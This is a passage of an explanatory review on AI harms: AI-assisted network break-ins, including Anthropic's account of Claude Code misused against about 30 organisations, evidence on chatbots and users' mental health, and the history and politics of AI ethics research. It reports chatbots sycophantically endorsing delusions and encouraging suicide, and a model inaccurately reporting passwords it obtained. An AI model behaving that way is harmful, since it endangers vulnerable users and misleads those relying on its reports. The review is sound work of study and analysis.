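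Data from Japan show a clear rise in break-ins but are weaker evidence that AI caused it. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a company that finds an intruder in its network usually learns what the intruder took, not who or what wrote the commands. A newly discovered flaw in a popular program can also lead to hundreds of breaches at once, whether or not the attackers use AI.

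The company that runs a model can sometimes see directly what the AI did in an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. It also found that some passwords the model reported obtaining did not work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, but it was reporting the abuse of its own product, and no outsider had the same records. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no company has such records.

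Neither the British statement nor the Japanese count gives an estimate of the damage. The British agency's description suggests that AI has mainly increased the number of attacks, which can matter even if no attack is new. Breaking into a small firm used to take a skilled person hours, and that time was often worth more than the firm's data. An agent that costs little to run can try thousands of such firms, including many that have never patched their software because nobody had bothered to attack them.

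## Do chatbots harm the mental health of their users?

Families, psychiatrists and state governments accuse chatbots of harming their own users by encouraging delusions or suicide, or by replacing human company. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions a chatbot endorsed. However, trials lasting a few weeks have found little average effect on loneliness, and in one trial a therapy chatbot relieved depression. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can leave most users unharmed and still seriously harm a few.

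### How a conversation could do harm

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Suppose a man suspects that the drivers of cars parked in his street are spying on him. If a chatbot calls this plausible, it seems to him that he has a second opinion. He comes back with a list of number plates, and the chatbot builds on what he told it before. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) discuss several versions of this feedback loop in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The popular name for the result is "AI psychosis" (psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions or hallucinations), but *The Parallel Consultation* notes that this is not an established diagnosis.

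A chatbot may agree with a suicidal user that their situation is hopeless, give them information about suicide methods, or miss the danger. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk often builds up over days or weeks of conversation. Tests of single answers can miss this.

Dependence on a chatbot develops gradually. A chatbot is always available and never gets bored, so a lonely person may turn to it instead of friends and lose touch with some of them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people.

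### What the lawsuits have settled

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that long, intimate conversations with its chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to die by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and treated the app as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). This allowed product liability claims. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

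The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to handle their common questions together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. The dead include Adam Raine, 16, Amaurie Lacey, 17, and adults as old as 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

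Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, is one of the newer plaintiffs. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that "flourishing" and the Greek word for it, "eudaimonia", came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A court will find it much harder to establish how the words affected Mathias than to check the count against the transcript.

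Nine US states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state could win that argument by showing that OpenAI misled its customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

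Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit on behalf of his estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that a similar case was already under way in a state court, so the ruling did not address why Soelberg killed his mother. A North Carolina couple is also suing Google, alleging that Gemini, on a laptop from their 13-year-old daughter's school, "coached" her suicide plan (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

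All these rulings concern which claims may proceed and in which court. None of them decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

### Delusions in medical records

Much of what the public knows about AI psychosis comes from journalists. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. This may be because adolescents are more vulnerable, or because journalists are more likely to report a teenager's death than an adult's.

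Psychiatrists' case reports tend to be less dramatic and more complicated. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it attributes the episode primarily to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he was referred for help. During his treatment, he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, which probably did not start his illness but may have made it harder to treat.

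Two research teams have searched the notes of whole psychiatric services for patients like these. Aarhus University's *New research* presents the Danish study, and *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the American one.

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
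| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Harm counted | any worsening of mental illness | worsening of psychosis |
| Patients apparently harmed | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Of these, mainly delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The two services look fairly similar when the comparison is limited to delusions. The percentages count only patients whose doctors recorded that a chatbot was involved, so they don't measure how often chatbots harm their users. The Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbot use, and only 126 of their patients had notes that mentioned chatbots. Among those 126, the researchers found possible harm in 38 and apparently constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness, in 32.

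Bergson and colleagues also classified the part the chatbot seemed to play. In 18 of the 28 cases it amplified symptoms the patient already had, and in six it became the subject of the delusion. It seemed to bring on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask new patients more about what has changed recently.

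Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after that release, and ChatGPT's number of users multiplied during that time, so most cases would date from then even if GPT-4o were no worse than other models.

Neither study claims to show cause and effect, and the Aarhus researchers stressed that they could not document a direct causal link. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless lists the Danish research in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), with an explanation that chatbot use "directly led" to worse illness and suicides.

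### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the largest trial of ordinary chatbot use, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and whether they discussed personal matters. Average loneliness and socialising with real people both fell slightly, each with a regression coefficient of −0.02. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

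Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also socialised less (−0.05). These results take account of participants' starting scores, but they are only correlations because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the research questions that OpenAI and MIT registered in advance, which were about the type of voice and the type of task.

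In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had one group talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, while a control group played word games. They found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot quickly replaces people. Ten minutes a day is very light use, though, compared with the hours some plaintiffs describe.

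Other experiments show brief benefits. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared versions of a model that sought a personal relationship with versions that avoided one. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.53 percentage points more, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions, and a month of use did not improve psychosocial health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen person worked better than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also describes a six-week study in which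 students given a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students not given it.

The best evidence that a chatbot can treat illness comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College designed for therapy. Heinz and colleagues, who published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference is substantial, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations for danger, which nobody does for a teenager alone with a general-purpose chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, says he is not impressed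 by the trials of chatbot therapy so far.

None of these trials could rule out rare but severe harm. If a month of chatbot use triggered psychosis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have about a 9% chance of including at least one case.

### Which came first, the distress or the chatbot?

Many people turn to chatbots because they already feel bad. Estimates of the share who use them for mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Diel and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Early anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression, so the distress seems to have come first for the average adolescent in that study. The review also cites a meta-analysis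 of 21 papers, which linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Out of 10,000 people, 1,000 are severely distressed. Half of the distressed people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the rest. In the following year, 10% of the distressed people and 1% of the rest have a breakdown, and the chatbot makes no difference to anyone. There are 1,400 heavy users (500 distressed and 900 not), and 59 of them, or 4.2%, have a breakdown. Of the 8,600 people who are not heavy users, 131, or 1.5%, have one. The heavy users' rate is almost three times as high because a larger share of them were distressed to begin with.

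Even a dose-response pattern, in which harm rises steadily with use, would not prove that chatbots cause the harm, because it could also appear if the most distressed people talked to chatbots the longest. The link between daily use and loneliness in the four-week trial has this weakness. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes harm by giving a random half of heavy users a daily limit and checking whether they then felt better than the rest.

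### Suicides that would have happened anyway

About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Some of those people will have used a chatbot shortly before they died, and some will have told it how they felt. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

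The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out that chatbots cause deaths. If they caused 900 deaths a year among those billion people, the total would rise by only 1%, which would be easy to miss amid normal year-to-year variation. They might also prevent deaths, and that effect would be just as hard to detect.

A death may follow a conversation with a chatbot by coincidence, but coincidence does not explain what the chatbot wrote. Even if a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging suicide in someone who was wavering, that person might have died without the encouragement. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both accounts could be true. A person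 may live for decades with suicidal thoughts, so a history of them does not show that the chatbot made no difference.

### Evidence that could settle more

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This created a natural experiment, the kind of accidental comparison described earlier. Researchers with access to health records could compare 17-year-olds, who lost the feature, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would weaken the comparison. Losing a companion may also be distressing in itself, so if the 17-year-olds' mental health worsened in the first month, that would not prove that the conversations had been good for them.

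*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the closest existing study, by Yuan and colleagues. They followed social media users over time and found that several kinds of adverse expression increased among users of AI companions, although people also described emotional support in interviews and posts. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but the users chose when to take up a companion, perhaps because their lives were getting worse.

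Company logs could show whether a user's distress or heavy use came first, and would include the people whom a chatbot calmed as well as those it failed. They could be even more useful when a company tests two versions of a model on randomly chosen groups of users. If the group with the more agreeable version later wrote more messages with signs of delusion, that version would be the likely cause. Logs don't cover what happens after a user stops typing, so to study hospital stays or deaths, researchers would have to link private conversations to medical records, which would put users' privacy at risk.

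So far, the evidence on safeguards is mostly about chatbots' answers. Diel and colleagues found that chatbots usually give adequate safety information when a user asks about suicide, but that quality varies widely across 14 popular chatbots. Most of the tests used invented patients. Newer models seem to do better. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o performed especially badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, also recorded a steep fall in bad answers. Better answers probably prevent some harm, but Diel and colleagues report that research has not yet tested whether bad answers cause it.

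## What kind of research field is AI ethics?

Much of the evidence on present-day harm comes from people who would not call themselves AI ethicists, such as the federal engineers who test face recognition and the psychiatrists who read patients' notes. AI ethics overlaps with their work but has its own conferences, methods and debates. It meets most of the standards of an academic field. Its main weaknesses are that it lacks agreed terms and depends on the companies it studies.

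### From computer ethics to FAccT

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped to automate American banking, argued that computers were a conservative force because they let institutions cope with growth without changing. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) cite this argument and an older case in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. In the 1960s police in Kansas City began using a computer to help decide where to send officers. The system used crime figures for each area and the race of people arrested, and Birhane and colleagues write that this led to heavier policing of the city's Black residents.

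One of the first well-documented cases of discrimination by software occurred at St George's, a London medical school. In the 1980s the school screened applicants with a program designed to copy its selectors' past decisions, and the program marked down women and people with non-European names. The Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had discriminated.

The mathematical study of fairness began with psychologists who designed tests for schools and employers. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they proposed competing definitions of a fair test, but by the late 1970s they had mostly given up without agreeing on one. Computer scientists took up the problem about 30 years later, at first in small workshops. In 2018 they joined with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to hold the first AIES conference and the first edition of the conference now called FAccT.

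Birhane and colleagues divide work in AI ethics into three overlapping strands: Western philosophy, mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and power. Researchers in different strands can disagree about what the problem is. For example, a statistician studying COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, may ask whether its scores are wrong equally often for Black and White defendants, while a critical scholar may ask whether courts should score defendants at all.

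### Guidelines and "ethics washing"

In the late 2010s companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 of them in a 2019 review. Most called for transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed on what each principle required.

Critics doubted that such documents changed anyone's behaviour. In a 2018 experiment, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 168 students and software developers a set of ethical dilemmas from working life. Those who first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, answered much like the others. Reading a code once is a weak test of what it might do over a career, but evidence of stronger effects is still scarce. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report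 of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and finds that they rarely measure their real-world effectiveness. Some measure only inputs, not results.

"Ethics washing" means publishing ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation, and companies are often the ones accused of it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 about guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as states scoring their citizens. He said the expert group, in which industry was heavily represented, had watered them down. But the EU's AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring, so the weak guidelines did not prevent a stronger law. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra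 Bietti warned against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which means dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse its vocabulary.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, later helped lead an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, and that their training text contained the prejudices of the web and was too vast for anyone to document properly. They also feared that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. "Stochastic parrot" was their term for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

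Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had not allowed enough time for internal review. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

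Dean had a point about efficiency. The paper repeated a 2019 estimate that one elaborate method of developing a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated in 2021 that it had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. The 2019 researchers had misunderstood how much computing the method needed and had not known how efficient Google's data centres were. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also had the records, while outsiders had to guess. Outside researchers will sometimes make such mistakes and may need the companies' help to correct them.

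The parrot comparison is wrong if it is taken to mean that a language model can only repeat its training text. The United Nations panel explains that language models learn ways of transforming sentences, so their output can be new, and reports that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The warning about fluency has held up better. The panel also concludes that models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and that users often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability.

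### Methods and gaps

Researchers in AI ethics use several different methods, and one problem can require all of them. Suppose a hiring tool rejects more women than men. A mathematician can prove which definitions of fairness the tool could satisfy at the same time, and an auditor can send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. An interviewer can ask recruiters whether they follow the tool's advice. A lawyer can work out whether a rejected woman could sue, and a philosopher can ask what an employer owes to applicants.

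The mathematical approach dominated the early years. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) labelled the 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021, often with more than one label each. It found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. About 61% were scientific or technical, 30% came from the humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% were legal. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers mainly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it.

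Only 23 of the papers used original real-world data. Another 75 used ready-made datasets, most often Adult Income (14 papers), COMPAS (13) and German Credit (8). A technique that makes predictions fairer on an old, familiar dataset may not do so on other data. At Amsterdam's welfare office, for example, a correction that worked on past cases failed on new applicants.

Birhane and colleagues analysed 526 papers from FAccT and AIES over the same four years. Two people separately rated nearly all of them. They classed 52% as concrete, meaning they dealt with an existing use of technology or with specific people. This share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. They also rated how seriously each paper took the unequal effects of AI on different groups. Forty per cent did not mention any effect on people, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only briefly. Among papers that named the groups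 affected, race and gender were by far the most common topics.

Part of this rating scheme depends on the raters' politics. Papers in the lowest category, "inadequate", were naive about unequal effects or, in the researchers' view, "anti-equity". One described a system, developed with the Los Angeles city attorney's office, that predicted who was likely to be arrested again so that social services could prepare to help them. Birhane and colleagues objected that it paid too little attention to racism in criminal justice. A reader who cared mainly about whether the help reached the right people might have rated it highly. The share of concrete papers depends less on such judgements. It is also the more worrying finding, because nearly half the papers in a field about AI's effects on society were not about any particular system or people.

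Their closer look at COMPAS supports the same criticism. Many papers used ProPublica's data to make predictions of reoffending fairer, but did not examine how policing had shaped the arrest records or whether better scores would help the people who received them.

Both studies end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. FAccT and AIES had published 1,775 papers by 2025, more than three times the 535 that Birhane and colleagues counted for the first four years. The field's early habits may therefore have changed a good deal since.

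### Distance from AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared those 1,775 papers with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics collection consisted of everything the two conferences had published. The safety collection depends more on their choices, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They built it by extending an earlier literature collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

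Some topics appeared almost entirely in one collection. Ethics papers discussed facial recognition and recourse (a person's ability to challenge or change an automated decision), while safety papers discussed catastrophic risks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Almost all the work that involved affected people in a system's design was in ethics papers, and most work on reading a model's internal computations was in safety papers.

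A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then sorted the papers by how they treated the other field. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it combined the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which produced four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
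|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The disengaged group makes up 95.4% of the papers. (The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.) Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but low scores are not proof that anyone refused. Someone studying error rates in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss loss of control over AI. The group also includes many papers that mention the other field in passing.

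To check the model's work, the researchers themselves scored all 172 papers that it had first placed in the three small groups and 100 of the rest. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing.

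The overall result is still fairly reliable. If 2% of the 3,373 papers that the model classed as disengaged belonged in the small groups, the disengaged share would fall only to about 93.5%. But the same error would add 67 papers to the 163 in the small groups, so comparisons among those groups are much less certain. Those comparisons include the finding that ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, for example by arguing that fear of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm.

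Papers that discussed the other field's positions in depth were often about whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the 91 bridging and confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 91 dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. The two fields seem to argue about values and governance far more than they work together on engineering.

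### Does the field check its own work?

FAccT and AIES both review papers before accepting them. Reviewing is harder when a lawyer may have to judge a proof or a statistician may have to judge an interview study. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written for FAccT, reviewed its papers or helped organise it. On average, they gave the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixed reviewers on the quality of peer review. Some wanted separate reviewers for each discipline, while others feared that this would divide the field again.

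The disciplines also lack a common vocabulary. In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) point out that machine-learning researchers and ethicists mean different things by "fairness" and "discrimination". A company could truthfully report that its system passed a fairness test even if the test didn't measure what its critics meant by fairness. Straub and colleagues propose a scheme for grouping concepts from different disciplines, but it cannot make researchers in those disciplines agree on definitions.

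The field repeats and extends its best-known experiments. Raji and Buolamwini reported at AIES in 2019 that the three companies criticised in *Gender Shades* had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Two companies that the first study had not tested, Amazon and Kairos, misjudged the gender of 31% and 23% of these women. The new test used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement may have come from companies preparing for it. Even so, the results suggest that a public audit can push a company to fix its product.

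Researchers in the field do correct errors, though sometimes late. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's COMPAS data three years after its release, when it was already a standard dataset. In 2021 Ding and colleagues showed that findings from the even more popular Adult Income data depended heavily on its arbitrary income cut-off of $50,000, and offered replacements based on newer census data. Mathematical results accumulate more reliably, since a theorem such as Chouldechova's doesn't need to be proved again. But computer scientists spent years rediscovering several definitions of fairness that psychologists had already worked through in the 1970s.

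### Money and politics

Many AI ethics researchers receive money from the companies they study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 58% had received money from large technology companies. Straub and colleagues cite an argument that such conflicts of interest lead FAccT papers to focus on data and models and neglect social injustice. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

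Researchers can criticize a company while taking its money. Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published their criticism of Microsoft's software. But her later departure from Google shows that an employer can try to stop a paper it dislikes. Companies also have data that outsiders need, as the mistaken carbon estimate showed. Funding probably influences which questions researchers ask more than it influences the result of a particular calculation. If so, disclosing each paper's funding is useful but not enough, because it cannot reveal which studies were never proposed.

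Political uniformity is harder to measure. Laufer and colleagues invited 918 people to take their survey, and 60 did. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The most common write-in answer was "socialist". A random sample of 54 would probably have included some conservatives or libertarians if they made up more than about 5% of the population surveyed. This sample was not random, because 93% of those invited did not reply, but the result is lopsided enough to take seriously. The five researchers say in the paper that they all identify with liberal or left-wing views.

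Shared politics can affect which harms seem worth studying and which flaws reviewers notice. Some respondents complained of an ideological approach to research, and others complained that FAccT chose papers too selectively instead of accepting all work that was new and correct. None of this makes a measured error rate wrong, since a conservative who recalculates COMPAS's false positive rates from ProPublica's data will get the same figures. Shared politics are a greater risk for conclusions that depend on judgement, such as the "anti-equity" label, and a reviewer with different politics would be most useful there.

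### The field's position since 2025

The US government has become openly hostile to parts of AI ethics. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal theory behind the Workday lawsuit, although private plaintiffs can still rely on it. That month the National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science, began cancelling hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. In July the White House called for NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. Britain has shifted too, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and saying that it would not focus on bias.

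The effect on jobs is hard to measure, partly because companies spread this work across teams with names such as "responsible AI" and "trust and safety". Publication counts give some idea of the field's size before the cuts. FAccT and AIES published about 130 papers a year from 2018 to 2021 and roughly 300 a year from 2022 to 2025. But a paper often appears a year or more after the research is funded, so these figures show little of the effect of the cancelled grants.

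AI ethics also lost space in the best-known international review of AI risks. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition does not. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI, and left broader concerns such as fairness and privacy to bodies like the United Nations' scientific panel. They did not conclude that the evidence on bias was weak or that the problem was solved. Still, an official who reads only the newer edition will not learn about the kinds of discrimination that most AI ethics papers study.

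The panel does cover these subjects. Bengio is one of its two chairs, and its 40 members include Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the study of FAccT by Laufer and colleagues. Its July 2026 report treats privacy and non-discrimination as human rights, and warns that AI makes it possible to monitor whole populations. The report also describes an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations guided the regulators' work.

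But its treatment of discrimination is brief and gives no estimate of how many people biased systems have harmed. The panel cites three papers from FAccT for its statement that evidence of discriminatory outcomes is growing. Judging by their titles, all three are about how to detect or reduce discrimination rather than how often it happens. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Before then, the panel plans shorter briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether governance works, but its examples include none on discrimination or privacy.

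## Are the concerns of AI ethics speculative?

Police have jailed innocent people after false face matches, and hospital software has passed over sicker Black patients, so AI ethics does not deal only in imaginary harms. But people who call the field speculative do not all mean the same thing. They make four different claims:

- The harms have not happened.
- Researchers have shown the harms only in laboratories.
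- The harms have happened, but on a smaller scale than the research implied.
- Critics exaggerate AI's power because they take its marketing at face value.

Evidence against one claim may leave the others untouched. A single wrongful arrest, for example, refutes the first two but not the third.

### Harms that have not happened

In the best-known philosophical attack on speculative ethics, *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who wrote about the immortality or mind-reading machines that nanotechnology might bring. He found that their arguments often begin with a remote possibility and end with a demand on the present. "If we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure is murder" turns into "anyone who doubts this research is complicit in murder". The second claim omits the "if", although nobody has shown that the research is likely to succeed. One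 of his examples, about AI, is the argument that if machines come to act more independently, the criminal law must change to hold them responsible.

Nordmann objects that such arguments assume too much about what engineers will achieve, and that they waste ethical concern, which he considers a scarce resource, while less spectacular technologies are already changing people's lives. He would rather see ethicists examine currently funded research. He does accept some forecasts, such as a warning that rising seas will flood the Netherlands, because it leads people to ask present-day questions about whether the warming trend will continue and whether they can stop it.

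One reply is that even an unlikely disaster deserves some preparation if it would be bad enough. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies if the people speculating are clear about how little they know, but he would not call it applied ethics.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, defends looking ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He asks ethicists to stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions, and to identify particular dangers there instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For instance, AI agents that carry out tasks for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few technology companies, so they may concentrate power further. This claim is conditional, but it is based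 on AI agents and dominant companies that already exist.

Nordmann's criticism fits essays on robot rights much better than it fits research on COMPAS or the Dutch benefits scandal, where the systems had already been making or shaping decisions for years. Some work in AI ethics is speculative. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, accept even far-fetched thought experiments as a way to test moral intuitions, but want researchers to keep them separate from predictions. Nobody has measured how much of the field is speculative. Birhane and colleagues found that nearly half of the field's early conference papers did not concern any particular system or people, but many such papers, such as proofs about fairness, are abstract and make no predictions.

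### Harms shown only in laboratories

The 2024 paper *Bias in Language Models* comes close to making this claim when it criticises "trick tests" that provoke biased answers ordinary use would not produce. The claim fairly describes some of the evidence on hiring and privacy, which relies on invented résumés and writers who were not trying to hide.

Bengio and colleagues find a similar gap in research on persuasion. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but as of early 2026, real-world use of AI to manipulate people was documented but not widespread.

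A laboratory finding is still a measurement of something that exists. Inferring how many people a flaw harms is speculative, but some findings require less speculation than others. A false positive rate measured on the algorithm that police use requires less than a bias that appears only when a tester asks a model to rank surnames.

### Criticism that depends on hype

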